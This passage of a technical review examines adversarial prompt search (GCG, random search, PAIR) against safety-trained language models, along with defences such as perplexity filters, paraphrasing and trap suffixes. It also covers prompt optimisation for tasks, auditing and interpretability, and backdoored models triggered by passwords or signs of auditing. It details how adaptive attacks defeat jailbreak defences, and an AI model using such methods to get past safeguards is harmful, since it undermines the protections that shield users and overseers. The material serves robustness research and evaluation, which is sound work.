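The pass rate also indicates how much to conclude from a failure. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a working prompt exists, and uses a search that finds 11.1% of such prompts. If the search fails, the chance that a prompt exists falls only to

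0.5 × 0.889 / (0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

With a search that finds 95% of them, it would fall to about 5%. This assumes real cases are as hard as the test cases. Carlini and colleagues expected safety-trained models to be harder, which would make a failed search even less informative.

They conjectured that a better text attack could break these models. GCG soon confirmed this by getting compliant answers from Vicuna almost every time.

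### Why images were easier

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images. Starting from random pixels, they used projected gradient descent to lower the token-forcing loss of a toxic response, for at most 500 steps. This succeeded in every case on all four models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. (The paper calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the others, but its measurements show that the others needed only three to five times as much distortion.)

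Pixels are close to continuous, so gradient descent can change all of them slightly at every step, and rounding does little harm. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 500 steps take about as much compute as 1,500 forward passes, compared with about 257,500 for a standard GCG run.

But the image attacks differed from the text attacks in other ways. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 450 bits of information, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels carries about 1.2 million. Carlini and colleagues also set no practical limit on how much the image could change. The models convert an image into vectors that enter the language model alongside the text embeddings, and these vectors need not resemble any token. Other research teams connected Vicuna to images only after its safety training.

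The image attacks therefore show that some internal inputs cause toxic output, but not that any text produces those inputs. Carlini and colleagues treated the attacks as evidence for their conjecture about text, not as proof.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, shows that a successful attack on embeddings can be weak evidence that a text prompt would also work. Its attacker ran gradient descent on the embeddings of harmful requests and, when unrestricted, essentially always succeeded against every defence tested. The successful vectors had almost the same length and direction as the original embeddings, so rounding them to the nearest tokens would probably just give back the original request, which a safety-trained model refuses. To tell the defences apart, the researchers had to limit the attacker, for example to changing 112 of the 3,584 numbers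 in each of Gemma 2 9B's embeddings.

For images, results can also depend on how much the attack may change the input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) counts the gradient steps needed to attack models that accept images, and tests whether extra computation when answering makes them harder to attack. For one lightly hardened model, the extra computation made attacks noticeably harder when each colour value could change by at most 16 levels out of 255, but not when the limit was 64.

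### Weak searches and defences that look strong

A weak search can make a poor defence look good. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested some simple defences against GCG, including a filter that rejects improbable text. The filter blocks a prompt if the average negative log probability of its tokens (the logarithm of its perplexity) exceeds a threshold. GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and the filter caught virtually all of them on five models. It also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions.

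An attacker who knows about the filter can add a term for it to the loss:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity.

Jain and colleagues tried this combined loss with several values of α. At α = 0.1, nearly all prompts passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed a version that checked each stretch of ten tokens separately. Larger values made the attack ineffective. GCG could not lower both terms at once, whereas an attack on an image classifier would normally have little trouble doing so. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share passing the stricter filter from 17% to 32%.

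GCG required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, so Jain and colleagues concluded that a defence could be useful in practice if it increased the computation further. But they warned that this depended on text optimisers being weak, which might change.

Later results support the warning. *Snare* tested a perplexity filter on three models in 2026. On Vicuna-13B, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9%, but AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, stayed at 49%, and the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses a handwritten prompt, stayed at 77%. The filter made no difference to these last two attacks on the other two models either. Prompts that pass a perplexity filter and still work therefore exist, and GCG was bad at finding them.

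In another 2023 defence, Jain and colleagues had a second model paraphrase each prompt before it reached Vicuna, which reduced GCG's success from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. But an attacker can run a second search on the paraphraser, using a working adversarial prompt as the target string. GCG found an input that made Llama-2, acting as the paraphraser, output all ten tokens of such a prompt. The existing search was therefore strong enough once the loss accounted for the defence.

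Researchers working on image classifiers had already made this a rule. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to adapt the loss to that defence. It also recommends checking that the attack succeeds more often when it is allowed to make larger changes to the input. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) restates the principle for language models, arguing that defences should be tested with attacks designed specifically against them.

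### A defence that sets traps for the search

*Snare* presents a defence, called TrapSuffix in most of the text, that tries to mislead the search itself. The researchers chose 100 trap suffixes made of tokens that are rare in ordinary text. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. One of the four trap terms in the training loss is

max(0, G(v*) − min G(v) + 0.19),

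where G is the gradient entry that GCG uses to rank tokens, v* is a trap token and the minimum is over all other tokens. The term is zero only if the trap token has the most negative entry by a margin of at least 0.19, which would put it at the top of GCG's shortlist.

Another term trains the model to give harmless answers without refusal phrases when a prompt contains a trap suffix. Attacks that treat the absence of a refusal phrase as success then stop too early. On two of the three models tested, none of AutoDAN's apparent successes was real. An attacker could avoid this by using a proper judge.

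The paper reports an average success rate of 1%, but it counts an attack as failed if the prompt contains a trap token, even when the model complied. The next table separates the two outcomes. Each row covers 100 requests on each of three models, and the first column of numbers comes from the published success rates.

| Attack | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with the defence | Of these, without a trap token |
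|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| Probe (a faster GCG) | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 1 |
| Random search | 256 | 15 | 5 |
| Transfer (a GCG-style attack with a looser target) | 208 | 91 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 124 | 15 |

The defence therefore reduced compliance from 53% to 8%, and detecting trap tokens reduced it further to 1%. The detector is fast enough to run on every prompt. But a single trap token is enough for it to flag a prompt, and on Vicuna it would flag about a tenth of ordinary texts or more.

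*Snare* also gave GCG more steps on Qwen2.5-7B. In this test, the attacker knew all the trap suffixes.

| GCG steps | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

The researchers conclude that the defence creates a rugged loss landscape in which extra steps don't help. However, the loss fell by about 0.12 each time the number of steps doubled, with no sign of levelling off. The search was also narrow. If the paper's GCG setting of 64 candidates per step applied here, 4,000 steps amount to 256,000 evaluations, the same as an ordinary GCG run of 500 steps with 512 candidates.

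The meaning of the final loss, 0.952, depends on how the researchers computed it. If it is an average per token, as is common, a typical target token has a probability of 39%, and a 20-token target would appear less than once in 100 million answers. The search would then have failed to produce the target, and the experiment would not show what the model does after it. If 0.952 is a sum, the whole target has a probability of around 39%. The model would often begin as intended and still not comply, so the loss function would be the main problem.

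The paper's two descriptions of the loss suggest different failures. In one passage, GCG reaches a lower loss on the defended models than on the undefended ones, which would suggest that the loss is misleading. In another, versions of the defence with one term removed have a higher loss than the undefended model, which would suggest that the search is obstructed. Both could be true, because the first comparison divides each loss by its starting value.

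It is also uncertain whether the traps caused the drop to zero. Removing any one or two of the four trap terms left GCG's success rate at 0%. These tests used 25 requests, and GCG had succeeded on only four of them without the defence. No version was fine-tuned on ordinary data alone, so some of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general.

Working prompts exist for at least some requests. On the defended Qwen model, random search found prompts without trap tokens for 5 of 100 requests, while GCG found none. Those prompts include handwritten text and a longer suffix, so a 20-token suffix might still not be enough. One forward pass per prompt would give the token-forcing loss of the five working prompts, to compare with the loss of GCG's failed prompts for the same requests. A lower loss for the working prompts would mean that GCG's search missed them, while a higher loss would mean that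 the token-forcing loss is misleading on this model.

A tester could also introduce the defence gradually, much as *Functional Homotopy* moves from an easy model to a hard one. LoRA adds a change Δ to the weights W, so one can attack a series of models with weights

W + sΔ, with s rising from 0 to 1.

At s = 0 the defence is absent and GCG's suffixes sometimes work. At each small increase in s, the search starts from the last working suffix. A suffix that still worked at s = 1 would show that the defence had mainly blocked the search. *Snare* tested only the jump from s = 0 to s = 1, and found that suffixes from the undefended models all failed on the defended ones.

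If neither test finds a working suffix, the next step is to change the loss. On the model with circuit breakers, doing so raised success from 2% to 48% with the same search.

An earlier trap-based defence is a reason for caution. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) planted "honeypots" in image classifiers so that attacks would leave a recognisable pattern in the activations. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) designed an attack that reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% while keeping changes to the images within the original limits. The defence's creators then added randomness and further layers to counter this attack. They acknowledge in their paper that two adaptive attacks break the basic version and that stronger attacks need study.

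### Measuring robustness by compute

A tester who can't show that no adversarial prompt exists can still measure how much compute it takes to find one. In computer vision, researchers usually limit how far an attack may change an image. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, points out that text has no natural equivalent, since users can type almost anything. It records the number of forward passes, the running time and the FLOPs instead. It also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample answers, because some attacks barely optimise the prompt and instead try many times.

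In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average compute it has used. Their main measure is the compute at which this share reaches 50%. They compared GCG with PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, and with JailBroken, which applies ready-made templates. Each attack had at most ten steps. The next table gives the compute needed to reach 50%, in teraFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs), with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

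| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Qwen3 4B looks robust when attacked only with GCG, but PAIR succeeds on almost every request. GCG's failure is therefore weak evidence that no working prompt exists. The extra safety training made PAIR take more effort and GCG less, so the ranking of the two Qwen3 models depends on the attack.

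The compute figures need care. Ehghaghi and colleagues emphasise that GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the 7B model as on the 0.5B one. But a GCG step in their set-up costs about

(128 + 3) × 2 × N × 100 FLOPs,

for 128 candidates, the gradient, N weights and roughly 100 tokens. This comes to about 13 teraFLOPs for the small model and 183 for the large one. GCG therefore reached 50% after the equivalent of about two steps on both models, and most of the 20-fold increase is the higher price of each step. After two steps, GCG has changed at most two of its 20 tokens. These results mainly reflect how readily a model complies when an attacker adds almost any suffix and tries again, and say little about a full GCG run.

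The compute figure for JailBroken has a similar complication. The 0.5B model needs only about 0.25 teraFLOPs to write an answer, so most of the 8 teraFLOPs must come from the judge, which has 8 billion weights whichever model is attacked.

The way success changes during the search can also help to diagnose a failure. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B and used them on Qwen3 8B, success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. They attribute the plateau to the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target model. If so, more steps with the same loss and source model would achieve little. If success is still rising when the compute runs out, that suggests the search needs more time.

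Defenders can also use more compute. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measures how robustness depends on the attacker's compute and on how much compute OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used to reason before answering. More reasoning made the models more robust to many of the attacks, though not all. Such results show robustness only to the attacks tested, and Ehghaghi and colleagues say that their own tests did not include attacks adapted to a defence.

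### Diagnosing one failed attack

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a chatbot to answer only in English, and a tester wants to know whether a suffix can make it answer in French. For each of 50 questions, the tester runs GCG to search for a 20-token suffix, with "Bien sûr" as the target string. After 500 steps per question, none of the answers is in French. The tester can proceed as follows (all numbers are invented).

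1. **Check that the search did anything.** Random suffixes have an average summed loss of 9.0 and GCG's have 0.4, so the search is working. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses random suffixes as a control in a similar way. The tester also pastes the suffixes in as text and gets the same loss, which rules out a tokenizer problem. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks for faults in gradient-based attacks, along with a fix for each.

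2. **See whether the target appears.** A loss of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 67%, and 41 of the 50 answers do begin with "Bien sûr" before continuing in English. The search has mostly done what the loss asked, so running it for longer would be a waste.

3. **Prefill the target.** After a prefilled "Bien sûr", only one of the 50 answers is in French, so this loss was a poor guide. Prefilling "Voici la réponse complète en français :" ("Here is the complete answer in French:") gives 38 French answers, which makes it a much better target.

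4. **Repeat the search with the better target.** The average summed loss is now 14, and the new opening never appears. Either GCG is too weak to force it or no 20-token suffix can.

5. **Plant some solutions.** The tester fine-tunes ten copies of the chatbot, each to answer in French after a different random 20-token trigger, and runs GCG on them. Any suffix that produces French answers counts, whether or not it is the trigger. GCG succeeds on one copy, so its failure on the real chatbot is weak evidence of robustness. A stronger search with many restarts succeeds on nine.

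6. **Run the stronger search on the real chatbot.** It gets French answers to 22 of the 50 questions. For these, the first attack failed because of its loss, and the second because of its search.

For the other 28 questions, the tester can report that the search found no suffix, how much compute it used, and that it solved nine of the ten planted cases. If the planted cases are about as hard as the real ones, and each question had a 50% chance of having a working suffix before the search, the failed search lowers that chance to about 9%.

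## Does the distinction hold when prompts are optimised for useful ends?

Someone optimising a prompt for a useful purpose has to choose a loss function and a search procedure, just as an attacker does. The table describes three such uses.

| Use | True goal | Loss | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | Correct answers to new questions | Errors on a small set of labelled examples | Token swaps, or rewrites by a language model |
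| Auditing | An example of a failure that the auditor can describe but has not seen | How badly a prompt and its output fit the description, and how unlikely the output is after the prompt | Changes to one token at a time, in the prompt or the output |
| Interpretability | Knowledge of what an internal feature responds to | Weak activation of the feature, plus a penalty for unnatural text | Token swaps on several prompts at once |

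Researchers in these areas often maximise a score instead of minimising a loss, which only reverses the sign.

### Token swaps on labelled examples

GCG and related methods can search for classification prompts as well as attacks. In *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) compared four searches, each using 16 labelled examples per class. They removed the usual fluency term from the loss of one search, FluentPrompt, so that all four had the same objective. Their method, SGCG, keeps a probability distribution over tokens, as GBDA does, but accepts a change only if it lowers the loss. The table gives accuracy on new texts, averaged over five runs.

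| Search | GPT-2 Large, 2 classes | GPT-2 Large, 14 classes | OPT-350M, 2 classes | OPT-350M, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FluentPrompt without its fluency term | 85.0% | 46.9% | 80.1% | 53.4% |
| Gumbel-softmax (as in GBDA) | 83.9% | 50.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| GCG | 87.6% | 67.0% | 87.0% | 70.7% |
| SGCG | 87.4% | 70.8% | 88.0% | 69.3% |

On GPT-2 Large, the choice of search made a difference of up to 4 points in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and up to 24 points in sorting texts into 14 topics. In attacks, the searches also differed more when the goal was to elicit an exact string than when it was to elicit a compliant answer. The ranking of the searches also depends on the model, since Gumbel-softmax came first on the 14-topic task with OPT-350M.

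### Language models that propose prompts

A search can also replace a whole instruction at once. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used a language model to write the candidates, in a method they called OPRO. One round works as follows:

1. Write a request for a better instruction. Include earlier instructions with their accuracy on the training questions, sorted from worst to best, and a few of the questions.
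2. Have a language model, the proposer, write several new instructions.
3. Have the model that will do the task answer training questions with each new instruction, and compute the accuracy.
4. Add the new instructions and their accuracies to the record.

In *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a paper on the limits of small models as proposers, each round produced eight instructions, and the request to the proposer listed the best 20 so far. A run of 100 rounds tries about 800 instructions, compared with 256,000 suffixes in a standard GCG run. OPRO needs neither gradients nor probabilities, so it works through an ordinary chat interface.

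Yang and colleagues tested OPRO on school maths problems with PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. Accuracy was 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", was proposed by a version of PaLM 2-L and reached 80.2%. When GPT-4 proposed the instructions and the loss stayed the same, the best one reached 74.5%, so the choice of proposer affected the result. But the published figures are for the instructions that did best on the test questions, so they are all biased upward.

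*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer more information. It keeps a pool of prompts and divides the examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it takes a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few feedback examples. The proposer then reads the prompt, the model's working, the scores and written comments such as error messages, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same few examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

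GEPA picks the prompt to revise at random, so it sometimes revises one that doesn't have the best average. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three selection examples, B solves only the third and C solves only the first. GEPA excludes C, because A solves everything C does, and draws A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is the best. B may contain a useful rule that A lacks, and a search that always revised A would never build on it.

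Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on Qwen3 8B while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The scores are averages over four tasks, including fact checking and answering questions that require several documents.

| Prompt chosen for revision | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 48.8 | – |
| Always the best so far | 54.9 | 6.1 |
| From the best four (beam search) | 54.0 | 5.1 |
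| GEPA's rule | 61.3 | 12.4 |

The scoring and the proposer were the same throughout, so the rule for choosing which prompt to revise accounts for about half of GEPA's gain. On one instruction-following task, always revising the best prompt led to a final prompt that scored 30.4 on new examples, below the starting prompt's 36.9.

### When a prompt fits its examples too well

The loss for a task prompt is an average over a few examples, but the goal is for the prompt to work on unseen examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) identifies this as a central difficulty, especially with small training sets, where the average is an unreliable estimate. A search can lower the loss by finding a better prompt or by exploiting those particular examples.

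Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured this with GEPA. They optimised two prompts for a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right one scored up to 1 depending on its citations. They used 24 training tasks for feedback, 24 validation tasks for selection and 500 test tasks, with no topics shared between sets.

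| | Starting prompts | Optimised prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (24 tasks) | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| Test (500 tasks) | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

Reporting only the validation gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. Lists of training questions with their answers also made up 52% of one optimised prompt and 39% of the other.

These lists of answers to training questions are unlikely to explain the gap, because the validation tasks covered different topics. The lists did not help much even on the training questions, where the optimised prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers did not change.

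The more likely cause is that GEPA chose the best of seven candidates by their average scores on only 24 tasks. Scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.28, so each average has a standard error of about 0.06. If seven equally good candidates had independent errors of that size, the winner would look about 0.08 better than it was. All the candidates were scored on the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared and the true effect is probably smaller. The starting prompts also happened to score 0.030 lower on validation than on the test, which accounts for part of the gap.

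Memorised examples can make a large difference to accuracy in other cases. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when the optimiser received them as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. *TextReg* (2026) describes a subtler form of overfitting, in which a prompt still works on new examples of the same kind but gets worse on harder or related tasks. Such prompts often grow longer as the optimiser adds narrow rules.

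### Auditing with an unknown output

The token-forcing loss needs a target string, but an auditor may know only what kind of failure to look for, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore searched for the prompt x and the output o together. Their method, ARCA, maximises

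φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The function φ measures how well the pair meets the auditor's condition. In the French example, it adds up the log probabilities that each prompt token is French and each output token is English. The second term favours pairs where the model is likely to output o after x, and λ sets its weight. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, the model produces o under greedy decoding, because every token in o then has a probability above 0.5. If the output is fixed and φ doesn't judge the prompt, φ has no effect and the method minimises the ordinary token-forcing loss.

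ARCA changes one token at a time and keeps the others fixed. Suppose it is replacing token i of an output with n tokens. For each possible replacement v, the log probability of the output is a sum of two parts:

log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v).

The first part measures how likely v is after the preceding text, and one forward pass gives it exactly for every token in the vocabulary. The second measures how likely the remaining output is after v. Computing it exactly would take a forward pass for each v, so ARCA estimates it from gradients. ARCA then ranks all tokens by the combined estimate, computes the exact value for the best few, as AutoPrompt does, and moves to the next position.

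AutoPrompt ranks candidate tokens using only gradients, so its ranking leaves out the probability of the output token itself. The embedding of an output token affects the model's predictions for later tokens, but not the prediction of that token. At the last position of the output, the gradient of the log probability is therefore zero, and the ranking does not reflect how likely each candidate is as an ending.

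ARCA also averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using the gradient at the current one. In the earlier example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3 and the loss (e − 1)², the slopes at the three tokens are −2, 0 and 4. Their average is 0.67, which correctly ranks the token at 1 ahead of the one at 3. The current token was the one at 0, and its slope of −2 ranked them in the opposite order.

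Jones and colleagues tested the averaging separately by fixing the output to the name of a US senator. In 72% of attempts, ARCA found a prompt that made GPT-2 produce the name, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. When the search also had to find the output, as in the French task, ARCA sometimes succeeded and AutoPrompt never did. But ARCA found few of the planted solutions in the tests by Carlini and colleagues, so an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a model is safe.

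The condition φ is a proxy too. When Jones and colleagues looked for harmless prompts with toxic outputs, they first used a neural network to score toxicity. ARCA found text that the network scored as toxic but that wasn't. They replaced the network with a sum of toxicity scores for individual tokens, which is cruder but was harder to exploit.

### Prompts that activate an internal feature

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a model do. A feature here is a single neuron or a direction in the model's activations, and one way to study it is to find text that activates it strongly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for such text with a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). Written as a loss, its objective is

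L(x) = −f(x) + λ × C(x), with C(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here f(x) is the activation of the feature and C(x) is the fluency term, the logarithm of the perplexity of the n-token prompt. C(x) is low for text that the model predicts well, which is why Jain and colleagues used the same kind of term against a perplexity filter.

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 and keeps one prompt for each. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed, using gradients to shortlist the replacement tokens as GCG does. For each λ, it then keeps the best of the 256 variants. With one prompt and λ = 0, EPO reduces to GCG.

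The next table shows four prompts from one EPO run on a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. For each prompt, the last column gives a value of λ at which that prompt has the lowest loss of the four.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Activation | Best at λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "STV is the best format on TV, the radio and" | 30 | 0.13 | 10 |
| "OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and" | 49 | 2.10 | 2 |
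| "Museum™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" | 148 | 3.18 | 0.5 |
| "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA" | 7,854 | 3.62 | 0.1 |

The most fluent prompt barely activates the neuron. The fourth prompt activates it only 14% more than the third, but the third is a readable phrase and the fourth is nearly gibberish. The second and third prompts are probably the most useful to a person trying to guess what the neuron responds to, although neither has the highest activation.

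### Fluent text and understandable text

The fluency term measures fluency well. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found that the negative of the term had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings on a sample of texts. They also note that the term favours generic sentences and repeated words.

A fluent prompt does not necessarily show what a feature responds to. In *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), three people, one of them an author, rated how clearly prompts showed the patterns behind 60 features of Gemma 2 2B. Adding a fluency term with λ = 1 to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. In a separate test on 50 features that were mostly hard to activate, larger values of λ lowered the activation. Prompts with high activation tended to get better ratings even without the fluency term. The ratings covered only one value of λ, so a penalty that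 starts low and rises late in the search, as in ADAPT, might work better.

The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of the searches. When Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation, GCG beat EPO on 63% of 486 features. EPO beat GCG on 92% of features when Graham and colleagues counted only prompts within the usual range of fluency for human text. The two tests also used different features and settings. In the first, GCG optimised six separate prompts, while much of EPO's search went into fluent variants of similar prompts.

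### How fluency changes the useful proposals

A fluency term changes which swaps are worth proposing. Suppose a prompt contains "New York", but "Los Angeles" would activate the feature more strongly. Changing one word at a time first produces "Los York" or "New Angeles", both improbable. If neither raises the activation enough to offset the fluency penalty, a search that makes only single swaps stays at "New York". Thompson and colleagues point out that the same problem arises within a single word when the tokenizer splits it in two.

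One remedy is to let a language model propose several changes at once, which Graham and colleagues tried in two ways. EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o to generate variations of its current prompts every 50 steps. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and uses a second model to fill in the rest. The gradient search then continues from the new prompts. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of features and a lower one on 37%.

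Language-model proposals can also find swaps that gradients miss. Cardoso and colleagues drew replacement tokens from the model's own predictions. Many of the tokens that raised the activation ranked poorly by GCG's gradient, especially punctuation and formatting tokens. ADAPT therefore uses the gradient for half of its rounds of swaps and the model's predictions for the other half. It beat GCG on 70% of features.

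### Where readability is part of the goal

An attacker usually needs readable text only to get past a filter or a suspicious reader. In an audit, a readable prompt makes the finding more relevant because a user might write something like it. Jones and colleagues therefore added a fluency term to some of their audits and fixed the opening words of the prompt. In interpretability, a person has to learn something from the prompt, so it has to be understandable even if it isn't fluent.

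A task prompt can work without being readable, but readability lets people check it. Lumer and colleagues found the memorised answers by reading the prompts, which would have been much harder if the prompts had been strings of unrelated tokens. Methods such as OPRO and GEPA need no fluency term because their proposers already write ordinary sentences.

Readable prompts can still be harmful. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score in GEPA so that it rewarded wrong answers, while requiring the prompt to keep the task description intact. The resulting prompt mixed unrelated trivia into the instructions and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. The drop came mainly from this disrupted formatting, so it does not show that the model had become worse at maths.

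### When a search can do without gradients

OPRO and GEPA can work without gradients partly because their scores already distinguish between prompts. About two dozen questions would be enough to reliably detect the rise from 34% to 72% on the maths problems, whereas comparing two attacks that rarely work can take thousands of answers.

The proposer must also be able to guess what a better prompt would look like. One of Graham and colleagues' tests was to rewrite a sentence in a story so that a chosen word became the likely continuation. GPT-4o, which knew the word, did better than every gradient method. When the goal was to activate an internal feature, EPO beat GPT-4o on 97% of features, even though GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it.

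Like a gradient, written feedback can indicate what to change. Lumer and colleagues tested this by replacing GEPA's comments on each aspect of the citations with a single overall number. The average gain on 120 new tasks fell from 0.075 to −0.021. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two runs per version.

Gradients help little when partial progress does not lower the loss. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever a secret password appeared, then ran EPO to make wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and never recovered longer ones, since part of a password has no effect.

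Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it, and EPO again failed to find the trigger. Graham and colleagues then kept the search but changed the loss. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect the trigger, and used EPO to maximise activation along the probe's direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But they needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and somebody looking for an unknown trigger would not have any.
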